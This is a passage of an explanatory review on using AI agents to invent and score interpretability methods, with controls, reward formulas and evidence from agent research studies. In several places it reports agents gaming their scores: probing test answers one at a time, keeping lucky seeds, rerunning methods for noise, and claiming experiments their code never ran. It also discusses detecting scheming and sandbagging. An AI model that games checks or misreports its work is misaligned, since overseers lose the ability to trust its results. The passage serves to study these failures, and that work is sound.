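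Circuits sometimes differ for simpler reasons. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC, the circuit-finding program, several times with the same settings but changed the order in which it checked the attention heads. The resulting circuits averaged about 353 connections, but only 174 connections appeared in every circuit.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that the wording of the prompts also matters. They looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues also developed a better way to score connections, which made circuits from different samples of the same data at least as consistent as before, and sometimes more so.

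An agent that finds two different circuits should therefore repeat the search on new samples with the same sentence pattern before concluding that the model has two mechanisms. If it still finds both circuits, it needs an experiment for which they predict different results, as Clock and Pizza did for the gradients.

### Readable labels in a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual scores for SAEs depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the average and spread of each trained weight matrix, and one of these also kept the trained word embeddings. Another was the model before training.

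A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge which words in new examples activated the latent. In many cases, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations about equally well for both. The gap in description scores narrowed as the models grew.

A random network still starts from the same activations every time it reads the word "cat", so an SAE can find a latent that responds to "cat" and a language model can describe it correctly. When Heap and colleagues ran a further control that gave each word new random starting activations every time it appeared, the description scores fell to about the level of guessing.

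One measure, entropy, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. It measures how widely a latent's activity is spread over different words. A latent that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four words has 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as you'd expect if the latents there represent more abstract ideas. In the random ones, it tended to stay low. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found something the model learned. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

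### Controls for a new method

An agent that proposes a new basis should run the same kind of check on its own method, along with several others:

| Control | Mistake it can expose | What a sound method should do |
|---|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | Mistaking regularities in the text or the design of the network for something learned | Report simple properties of the input at most |
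| The trained network with the weights in each matrix shuffled | Findings that depend only on the sizes of the weights | Lose its findings |
| A network with a planted algorithm | Missing a known mechanism, or accepting a false one | Find the planted algorithm and reject others with the same outputs |
| Interventions of a kind not used to develop the method | A translation that fits only the original tests | Predict the results without further adjustment |

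Planting an algorithm in a network is a useful test only if there is also a believable rival that the method should reject. Sutter and colleagues trained networks on a task with two candidate algorithms. For true-or-false conditions p, q and r, the formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. When φ was a rotation, the second formula matched these networks better, and in later layers the match for the first fell to around 50%. When φ was a neural network, both matched almost perfectly. A method that accepts both formulas would find the planted algorithm every time, but it would fail the control because it also accepts the rival.

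To plant one of the formulas, researchers can reserve certain neurons for each of its steps, swap those neurons' values between inputs during training, and penalise the network whenever its answer differs from the formula's. They should check that the network hasn't also learned to store the rival formula's steps, because then both explanations would be partly right.

The last control is the hardest to fake, as long as the agent writes down its predictions before anyone runs the experiment. If the agent developed its units by swapping values between inputs, the test could scale those values up or remove them, on a different kind of text. Changing the text alone was enough to cause a failure in a case that Lee and colleagues describe. Researchers had used conversations with a chat model to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the same model read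 ordinary web pages.

The four controls rule out explanations that would have fitted anything, but they don't identify the only correct one, because more than one method can pass all four.

### Does a person have to understand it?

None of these controls requires the explanation to make sense to a person. Researchers disagree about whether it should.

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice a mistake. In one of his examples, an AI system attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, partly because the condition is common at that age. The doctor knows that iron deficiency looks different in the group the patient belongs to, and can correct the system. Neither a confidence score nor the number of an active neuron would have helped. Barez proposes to measure how many errors experts catch and how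 quickly they make decisions, but the system is still a research plan and has not been tested.

Barez contrasts this with a view that treats interpretability as a prediction problem. He says its supporters would rather train large systems and let them learn what matters than design methods of analysis by hand. One such system, the Predictive Concept Decoder, reduces a model's activations to 16 concepts at a time, and a second part predicts the model's behaviour from those concepts alone. If the predictions are accurate, the concepts must contain the relevant information. The system can improve with more data, without people having to think of better concepts, and people can still trace an answer back to the 16 concepts. Activation oracles are similar, and Singh and colleagues' readable models were also written for another language model to use.

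Barez objects that a system trained to predict well might produce explanations that sound right but don't help anyone catch an error. He still sees such systems as useful components of his own, but disagrees about what should count as success.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, give a different reason to keep people involved. They value human understanding for its own sake, because without it people could fall further behind the models they build. They want models to teach people over long conversations, working out what each person already knows and explaining the next idea. They point to earlier work in which chess grandmasters learned concepts from the program AlphaZero, and to methods that give a language model a new word for one of its own concepts, such as what it considers a good answer.

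So invented units may be intelligible even if their basis is unfamiliar. The Fourier account of modular addition makes little sense to someone who doesn't know sines and cosines, but they can learn them. Kim and colleagues accept that teaching through conversation may leave out important behaviour, that its results are hard to reproduce, and that a deceptive model could mislead its student. They think inspecting the network directly may be more suitable for high-stakes safety work.

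The better test of whether an explanation is true is whether it helps another AI predict the network's behaviour. A capable AI might make good predictions from its own knowledge or from the activations, without using the explanation, so the test needs a comparison. Researchers can give the explanation to one agent, withhold it from another, and compare their predictions for new interventions.

Human readers cannot use an enormous lookup table, so requiring an explanation they can follow roughly limits how complex the translation can be. But their approval on its own is poor evidence for an explanation. The labels for "cat" in Heap and colleagues' random networks were clear but didn't describe anything the networks had learned.

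An explanation that only machines could follow might pass every control in the table. People could use it to monitor a model, but they would have to keep repeating the controls to check whether it still worked, because they couldn't spot a mistake by reading it.

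## Whether the search for new methods can be given a score

An explanation can be scored by comparing the predictions of an agent that has it with those of an agent that doesn't, and agents are good at improving scores. The scores that helped agents improve SAEs and probes relied on units that were assumed from the start. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a 2025 web post, proposes a way to score interpretability methods without reference to units.

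### One agent devises a method and another uses it

The post's author counts any method as interpretability if it looks inside a network and does better than studying the network's behaviour alone. The proposed search for such methods has four steps:

1. The first agent studies some example tasks and writes a method, which is a program.
2. The program runs once on the network, without knowing which tasks will follow, and stores what it finds. This could be an SAE, a set of circuits or something nobody has thought of.
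3. A second agent attempts new tasks about the network, once with the stored result and once without it.
4. The first agent receives a reward for any improvement, and training makes it more likely to write methods that earn one.

The tasks are predictions that researchers can check by brute force. One task is to predict which of several texts would improve the network most as training data. Researchers can find the answer by training the network on each text in turn. This is slow, but they only have to do it once because they can use the same answers to score every method.

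The reward is an average over the new tasks, t:

R = average of Rₜ(gainₜ, savingₜ)

gainₜ = accuracy with the method − accuracy without it

savingₜ = computation without the method − computation with it

The post leaves the exact form of Rₜ open but charges for computation in proportion to the amount used. The simplest version is gain + λ × saving, where λ sets how much accuracy an hour of computation is worth. Here is an invented example with λ = 0.005:

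| Task | Accuracy without and with | Hours without and with | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most useful training text | 0.60, 0.70 | 50, 20 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 |
| Predict which models a harmful prompt will work on | 0.70, 0.72 | 40, 30 | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 |
| Estimate how well the network could do with the best possible prompt | 0.80, 0.78 | 60, 64 | −0.02 − 0.02 = −0.04 |

The first method's average reward is 0.093. A second method that raised accuracy by 0.12 on every task but saved no time would score higher, at 0.12. If λ were 0.01, the first method would score 0.153 and rank above the second. The choice of λ can therefore determine which method the search keeps, and the author concedes that finding the right terms by trial and error might cost too much.

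The reward also does not count the hours spent running the program in step 2. If that took 10,000 hours, the first method, which saves an average of 12 hours per task, would have to be used on more than 800 tasks to save as many hours as were spent.

Neurons and latents do not appear in the formula, so it could score a method with a new basis in the same way as an SAE. The one indirect restriction is that the second agent must be able to use the stored result as it stands, because it does not learn during the search. Fourier waves would meet this requirement, since language models have already learned about them. A basis that an agent could use only after long training would add nothing to the score, however faithful it was.

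A commenter on the post doubted whether the result would count as interpretability, because people might not be able to understand what the program stores. The author agreed that it might not be interpretability in the current sense, but kept the word because the method reads the network's weights and another model can use what it finds.

### Rewarding short descriptions

The post also considers a different reward, based on work at the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment. The idea is that a good explanation shortens the record of what it explains. The score is the length of the explanation plus the length of any corrections needed to recover the full record, and a lower score is better.

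The modular-addition network shows how such a score could favour a new basis. Its full table of activations holds about 6.5 million numbers. If the wave formula needs five numbers for each of the 433 neurons that follow it, those neurons take about 2,200 numbers, while the other 79 still need tables with about a million numbers in total. The combined description is less than a sixth of the original length, though corrections for the formula's small errors would add to it. Nearly all the remaining length comes from the 79 neurons, so the score would also show where the explanation was incomplete.

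However, a description's length depends on the language it is written in. The wave formula is short if "cosine" counts as one symbol and much longer if cosines have to be built out of addition and multiplication. The choice of language therefore partly determines the basis. The post favors rewarding performance on tasks because that does not require a theoretical breakthrough in measuring simplicity.

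### Five possible outcomes

The author estimates how the search would turn out if it worked and produced methods far better than those people have developed:

| Probability | What the search finds | What people could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | A full translation of the network into a program whose concepts match human ones | Nearly everything about how it works |
| 35% | New kinds of circuit, feature or mathematical argument that account for much of the network's performance | New structures to study |
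| 25% | A collection of separate tools that each suit particular tasks | Nothing systematic |
| 15% | Ways of optimising inputs and outputs that beat every method that looks inside | Little about the inside |
| 20% | Something else | Unclear |

The author therefore gives a 40% chance to methods that score well but teach people little, and the same chance to the two more informative outcomes. These are one person's guesses about where progress would stall for a year after its first success, which the author expects between 2027 and 2030. The author suggests that a reward for short descriptions might prevent the 25% and 15% outcomes, since a large collection of separate tools, for instance, would take a lot of space to store.

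### Do suitable tasks exist?

The author estimates that the search would need about 25 tasks. Ideally, each task is hard to solve by watching the network's behaviour, easy to check, and easier to solve for someone who knows what happens inside the network. Not every task has to meet all three conditions, because a task that isn't made easier by this knowledge does no harm beyond slowing the search.

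At least one such task exists for very simple networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center estimated a network's average output over random inputs in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). The usual way is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs, but they calculated the estimate from the network's weights.

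Take a single neuron that outputs ReLU(3x + 4y), where x and y each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

1. The sum 3x + 4y also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5.
2. The ReLU sets the negative half to zero, which leaves an average of 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.29. In later layers, the activations no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks numbers called cumulants, which describe how far the activations depart from that curve. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the error of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

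The centre then turned the task into a public contest, which the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes. The contest's scoring rule, in AIcrowd's *problem setup*, combines accuracy and computation without specifying any units:

score = squared error × the larger of 0.1 and (computation used / computation allowed)

Lower scores are better. An entry with an error of 4 that uses half its allowance scores 2, so it beats an entry with an error of 3 that uses all of it. Contestants may use any approach, including sampling.

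That freedom makes the contest a fair test, but it also lets in methods that reveal little about a particular network. For example, *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) uses the fact that doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output. It therefore only has to average over inputs of a single length, which form a sphere, and it estimates that average from carefully chosen points. This is good mathematics, but it relies on a property that all the contest's networks share.

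The contest's networks also have random weights, so they contain no learned mechanism to find. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard", and notes that the centre's own methods break down in deeper networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the centre's research, describes an encouraging conjecture that whatever random sampling can estimate, a method using the network's structure can estimate at least as well. If so, suitable tasks should be plentiful.

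### Does the task need a view inside?

Looking inside a network may not help with ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues' comparison of agents with and without interpretability tools was close to step 3, and the proposed reward for those tools would have been about zero even before any penalty for computation. With small networks, Astra did as well from predictions alone as with the weights.

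Rare behaviour is more promising. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a test on 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. Wu's team found that the advantage of their approach over sampling grew as events became rarer.

But checking rare behaviour by brute force also takes a lot of compute. The post suggests a game in which one team trains a model to hide its abilities on certain inputs, or to respond to a secret trigger, and another team tries to find out what changed. Scoring is easy because the first team knows the answer. However, planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises naturally, as the earlier results for NLAs suggest.

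### From scored tasks to long-term goals

People want better interpretability partly to detect scheming, where a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. The post's author doubts that success on the scored tasks would carry over to detecting scheming. If the tasks involve texts of up to 10,000 words and the model's plan unfolds over 100,000, a method could get a perfect score without representing the plan.

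The author is more hopeful about distinguishing deliberate underperformance from ordinary failure. A method that estimates a model's best possible performance has to identify what the model can do, and that information would also help show when the model is deliberately underperforming.

Researchers could try to score the detection of bad behaviour directly by asking another language model to judge it. The post warns against this, because a long search would end up with methods that exploit the judge's biases instead of explaining the network.

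In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts can reasonably disagree. They say that deciding what a good score on a substitute task implies about a model's real goals is fuzzy, and that people's judgement about it may be systematically wrong. If agents are trained on human approval, their remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

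Combining several methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose five methods each miss a scheming model 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a blind spot, all five will miss it at least 5% of the time, which is 5,000 times as often. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared blind spots to be more common in research by AI agents, because the agents often have the same weights and training data. Methods found by the same search would also have been scored on the same tasks.

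### The best of 200 equally good methods

Even on a suitable task, a long search will exaggerate the quality of what it finds. Suppose an agent tries 200 methods that are all equally good, and each score includes random noise that follows a bell curve. On average, the best score will be about 2.7 standard deviations above the winner's true quality:

| Equally good methods tried | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
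|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

If every method's true quality is 0.50 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the top method will score about 0.555, then about 0.50 on fresh data. AlphaEvolve's "climbing randomness", described earlier, was an example of this effect.

Noise can also hide a real improvement. Suppose one of the 200 methods is better than the rest by one standard deviation of the noise. If each method runs once, the better one comes first only about 5% of the time. Averaging 16 runs of each method cuts the noise to a quarter of its original size, and the better method then comes first about 88% of the time, but the search needs 3,200 runs instead of 200.

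The new tasks in the proposal do not remove this hazard, because the search uses the rewards on those tasks to choose between methods, and after enough rounds they no longer work as unseen tasks. The proposal allows for a separate set of tasks for a final test, but dividing 25 tasks into three sets leaves about eight in each. If a method's reward varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average over eight tasks has a standard error of about 0.035. That is more than a third of the entire reward in the numerical example.

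### How reliable are the scores already in use?

Chanin measured the noise in the standard tests for SAEs by scoring one public SAE five times and changing only the random seed. Adding 2.7 standard deviations to each average shows what a search could appear to achieve by scoring that same SAE 200 times:

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Apparent best of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that use five latents, on 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.805 |
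| SCR, switching off 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.196 |
| TPP, switching off 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.151 |

On TPP, the search would report an improvement of 60% without changing anything. The classifier test is much steadier.

Randomness in training also affects scores. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starting points each. On several tests, including some settings of TPP and SCR, a different variant scored best for each starting point. Someone who trained each variant only once could easily have reported a winner that was due to chance.

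A steady score can still measure the wrong thing. For artificial data, Chanin built an SAE that contained the true features by construction, but it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on SCR. On the classifier test with 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on the artificial data, although the match between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An agent that had reached 0.99 could therefore barely raise its score by finding better features.

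The automated scores for written labels are no safer to rely on. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four choices that should have little to do with an SAE's quality: the collection of texts, the random sample drawn from it, the language model that wrote the labels, and the labels' wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did. In one small language model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation in how well labels predicted activations, while the design accounted for less than 7%.

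Average scores were fairly stable, which can hide how much the scores of individual latents change. On three of the four measures, the ten best-labelled latents from one random sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. If an agent used such a ranking to decide which latents to study further, its choices would be largely random.

Some differences in scores between text collections may be real, because a latent for computer code should score poorly on encyclopedia articles. But the scores also disagreed between two general collections of web text, where that explanation is much less plausible. Van der Ben's team tested only whether the scores are consistent, so even a consistent score might not measure how interpretable a latent is.

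Agents could help check each other's results. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about automated reviewers, describes a system that checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. But the reviewers also need checking, and the talk concludes that no tools for this exist yet.

### What agents have achieved with a clear score

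Two projects at Anthropic in 2026 show how much agents can do when the score is clear. Neither was about interpretability. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI that is more capable than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

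share recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Say a weak model gets 60% of answers right and a strong model would get 80% if trained on correct labels, a gap of 20 points. If the strong model gets 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 of those points, or 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. People might still have been able to do better, since the researchers were adjusting existing methods, while the agents were free to develop new ones and worked for many more hours.

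The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data guided the search. Some agents trained a model from many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answer was correct. On coding problems, some ran the code instead of learning to judge it. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict.

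The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that were not used to develop it. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers tried another leading method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, where the method gained 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect this was because they had not drawn out enough of what the model knew, not because the method could never work there.

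In the second project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods that reduced each of ten kinds of model misbehavior, including deception, flattery and seeking power. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five of these scores, so they could not succeed by concentrating on one benchmark. For example, closing 0.8 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.2 on another gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and failing completely on either gives 0.

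For all ten problems, the agents' leading method also improved results on a benchmark that they had never seen. The team compared the agents with experienced researchers on seven of the problems:

| | Agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Teams of five | 28 people, each with at least a year in AI safety |
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Up to 8 hours |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods for a problem | 30 ideas in total, with no chance to revise |
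| Cost per hour | About $4 in model use, per agent | $150 |
| Share of the deception gap closed | 85%, averaging the best result of each run | 20%, averaging six people's ideas |

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, but the figures for deception exaggerate the difference. The 85% figure comes from winners, while the 20% figure comes from everyone who took part. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method for deception was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. Chen's team acknowledge that choosing the best of about 150 noisy results biases the agents' figure upwards. They do not treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas.

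A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method, hoping that noise would produce a better score. One such rerun reached the top three for its problem, though none became a reported result.

The rules allowed some loss of general ability, which the main score did not measure. Chen's team rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but their test of following instructions could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, and five of them fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could have been noise, but drops in all ten suggest a real loss. A search that checked interpretability methods in the same way could accept a small loss of faithfulness every time.

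Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Every problem in the study already had public benchmarks. Interpretability has no similar set of tasks for comparing methods that use different units.

The agents also mostly stayed close to published work. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained a model on its own non-flattering answers, which is a known technique. Giving the agents a researcher's idea as a starting point made no difference to their scores. In the weak-to-strong project, however, agents had done better when people gave each one a different direction.

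Chen's team then accepted only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas were rated 36 and 41. The novel methods did at least as well as those found without this requirement on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In simulated conversations not used in the search, the novel method was much better than the ordinary one for power seeking but worse for flattery.

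A search for interpretability methods could use a similar filter. The judge would need to look specifically for new units, because an unusual way of training an SAE could also earn a high novelty rating.

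## The abilities an agent would need, and how far present agents have them

A high score on a well-defined problem mainly shows that an agent can search. Inventing a new way to analyse networks takes at least six abilities, and the modular-addition network gives an idea of what each one involves:

| Ability | What an agent would have to do with the modular-addition network |
|---|---|
| Notice that every hypothesis fails | See that no label for a single neuron predicts its activations, and suspect the units as well as the labels |
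| Produce alternatives that differ in kind | Think of waves, and not only of categories such as "even" or "large" |
| Design experiments that separate the alternatives | Find a measurement for which the rivals predict different results, as the gradients did for Clock and Pizza |
| Build and debug an instrument | Write code that finds each neuron's frequency and replaces its activations with a formula |
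| Doubt its own results | Check that the same code finds no convincing waves in an untrained network |
| Keep the work going for weeks | Remember what it has tried, and drop a line of research that is leading nowhere |

### Two unpublished papers in six days

No study has tested all six abilities on the invention of a new basis. The closest evidence comes from two experiments on open research questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took a central question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an agent, and asked researchers who wrote the paper to grade the result as conference reviewers. In this design, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

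One paper was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other concerned TabPFN, the model for tables mentioned earlier, and called for a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the old. Both topics are close to interpretability, since the agents' attempts involved steering a model and reading signals from its internals.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs for experiments and full web access. The agents did all the engineering, apart from one bug in the agent software that the researchers had to patch. The graders still rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1. They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. They were also interested in a minor result in the personas paper,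 which found that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harmful content, did not make it misbehave more widely.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that their well-known position in the debate about explosive AI progress could have influenced the study. A reader objected that the results depend on the agent's software as well as the model. Kirgis and colleagues had already partly addressed this by repeating the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, and much the same things went wrong. They have not yet tested newer models.

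### Noticing that every hypothesis fails

The TabPFN agent saw quickly that its hypotheses were failing. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then treated these failures as proof that no such detector could exist, and wrote a paper about this negative result. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". The agent made the same objection in its own final review, pointing out that six hand-designed statistics could not establish a general conclusion.

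A better response would have been to ask what the six failures had in common. Joshi, Shethia and Lam (2026) built a system, SHELDON, that encourages this. Agents usually gather evidence about the hypotheses they already have, so they can miss an assumption that all of those hypotheses share. SHELDON keeps separate lists of hypotheses and observations, and records whether each observation supports a hypothesis, counts against it, has no bearing on it, or hasn't yet been assessed against it. When no hypothesis explains an observation, SHELDON looks for a new hypothesis.

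In one test, SHELDON had to find out why an online service was failing. While checking one hypothesis, it found that errors in charging customers began at 20:35, and while checking another, the message "Invalid token". It combined the two observations into a new hypothesis about a payment failure. When Joshi and colleagues removed the list of observations, SHELDON's score fell by 14.0 points on medical diagnosis and 13.3 points on service faults.

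This is good evidence that looking for unexplained observations helps. But doctors and engineers already have lists of diseases and faults, so the hypotheses they added were new only to the investigation. An agent inventing a basis has the harder problem of unconceived alternatives, because it needs a hypothesis that isn't on any list. Its tools may also never produce the observation that would show it something is missing. In the weekday example, every tool worked correctly, but none revealed the circle.

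### Producing alternatives that differ in kind

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of the possible explanations for some data a language model can find. In one task, the model sees a structure of blocks from directly above and proposes three-dimensional shapes it could have. Blocks cannot float, so if the view shows three occupied squares and stacks can be up to three blocks high, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible structures. The other tasks use cause-and-effect graphs and logical formulas for how genes interact.

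For each puzzle, the researchers listed every valid answer. They then usually asked the model for as many proposals as there were answers, and calculated three scores:

validity = valid proposals / all proposals

uniqueness = proposals that do not repeat an earlier one / all proposals

recovery = different valid proposals / all valid answers

Suppose a model makes 27 valid proposals for the blocks, but nine repeat earlier ones. Its validity is 100%, and its uniqueness and recovery are both 67%. A test that required only one correct answer would not detect the repetition.

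The strongest models found almost everything in small puzzles and much less in larger ones, although every proposal in the larger puzzles was valid:

| Recovery | Blocks, 27 answers | Blocks, 125 answers | Graphs with six nodes | Graphs, 160 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 75.2% | 99.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 64.8% | 99.2% | 72.4% |
| Grok-4 | 99.8% | 79.2% | 99.8% | 57.7% |

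For comparison, a program that drew 160 times at random from the full list of 160 graphs, with no memory of earlier draws, would find about 63% of them. The models should be able to do better, because Chen and colleagues describe each proposal as depending on the earlier ones.

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the repetition to models putting most of their probability on a few favourite answers. If K favourites have a combined probability of α and the proposals are independent, the average number of different answers after N proposals is at most

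K + N(1 − α)

If five favourite answers take 98% of the probability, 100 proposals would produce at most 7 different answers on average, and 1,000 would produce at most 25. Making more attempts is therefore an inefficient way to get more variety. In the hardest gene puzzles, tripling the number of proposals raised recovery by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4, but lowered it by 1.4 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

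The favourites tend to be simple. In one experiment on the gene puzzles, none of the seven models found any of the valid formulas with more than three operators. When Chen and colleagues asked for formulas of each length in turn, four of the models found some of these longer formulas, and Grok-4 found 17% of them. But three models, including GPT-5, then found fewer formulas overall. An agent might also benefit from being told which type of unit to consider in each attempt, though somebody would have to supply the list of types.

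The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may repeat themselves less. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can invent a basis, because the prompt fixes the vocabulary and all 27 structures are stacks of blocks.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared models with scientists on real research questions. They extracted the puzzle, context and hypotheses from each of a set of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave 26 models the puzzles and context without the hypotheses, then asked the preprints' authors to rate the models' ideas, and 6,749 scientists replied.

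Models that answer without extended reasoning tended to propose similar hypotheses. Reasoning models proposed more varied ones, as measured by the distances between the hypotheses' embeddings. But every model proposed null hypotheses, which claim that something has no effect, less often than the scientists did. An interpretability agent often needs such hypotheses, for instance that a latent doesn't affect the output or that a trained network contains nothing that a version with random weights lacks.

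The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. The scientists' hypotheses came from finished papers, so some authors may have already known there was no effect when they wrote their hypotheses. The survey also left out the main preprint server for computer science because models have trained on so much of its content, so its results may not carry over to AI research.

Asking people to pick the most promising ideas could make the problem worse. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. Both preferences would put an explanation in unfamiliar units at a disadvantage. They could also have lowered the grades in the shadow evaluations, although the graders complained mainly about evidence and reasoning.

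### Designing experiments that separate the alternatives

The personas agent first worked with traits that its reviewer called "the friendliest possible case", because they were stylistic and largely unrelated. The reviewer also objected to an experiment that trained a model on a harmless tone and then found no harmful actions. That result was true almost by definition, so it could not distinguish between explanations.

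The same agent later ran a decisive comparison, giving its own method and a rival steering method identical training budgets. The result overturned the main claim of its paper. The agent had started running stronger tests after a reviewer rejected an early draft and demanded them, which suggests that it was more reliable at carrying out a good experiment than at recognising when one was needed.

SHELDON includes a separate step for this. After examining each hypothesis alone, it compares them all and looks for tests whose outcomes would favour some and weaken others. Joshi and colleagues have published encouraging results for the system as a whole, but such tests are easier to find when the hypotheses make definite predictions. A proposed new unit may not predict anything until the agent has also worked out how the units combine.

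An experiment can also test less than its name implies. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an agent that had to validate a circuit for a task like the Mary and John one. Its code only checked whether a component was on a list, and never ran the network. Other agents claimed to have switched components off, though their code never did so.

### Building and debugging an instrument

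The evidence is strongest for this ability. The agents in the shadow evaluations ran hundreds of experiments, managed rented computers and compiled their papers without help. When four of the TabPFN agent's machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Beforehand, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

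Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) gives practical advice on using agents for interpretability. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though much of the account is about what goes wrong. The account mainly recommends letting agents use a notebook, a program that runs code in small pieces and keeps the results in memory. An agent can then correct a mistake without reloading a large model each time.

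Goodfire gave its agent a model trained on DNA, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium E. coli, and asked it to find interesting latents. The agent found one that responded to ribosomal RNA, but Goodfire's researchers and their collaborators had already reported that latent in a preprint. This shows that an agent can use existing tools to carry out an open-ended request, but not that it can find something unknown.

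A new instrument is harder to debug because nobody knows what its output should be. Goodfire contrasts this with ordinary software, where a developer can keep fixing the code until it passes a set of tests. Networks with planted algorithms, described earlier, could provide such tests for an interpretability method. But debugging would not reveal that an agent had built a flawless instrument for the wrong units.

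### Doubting its own results

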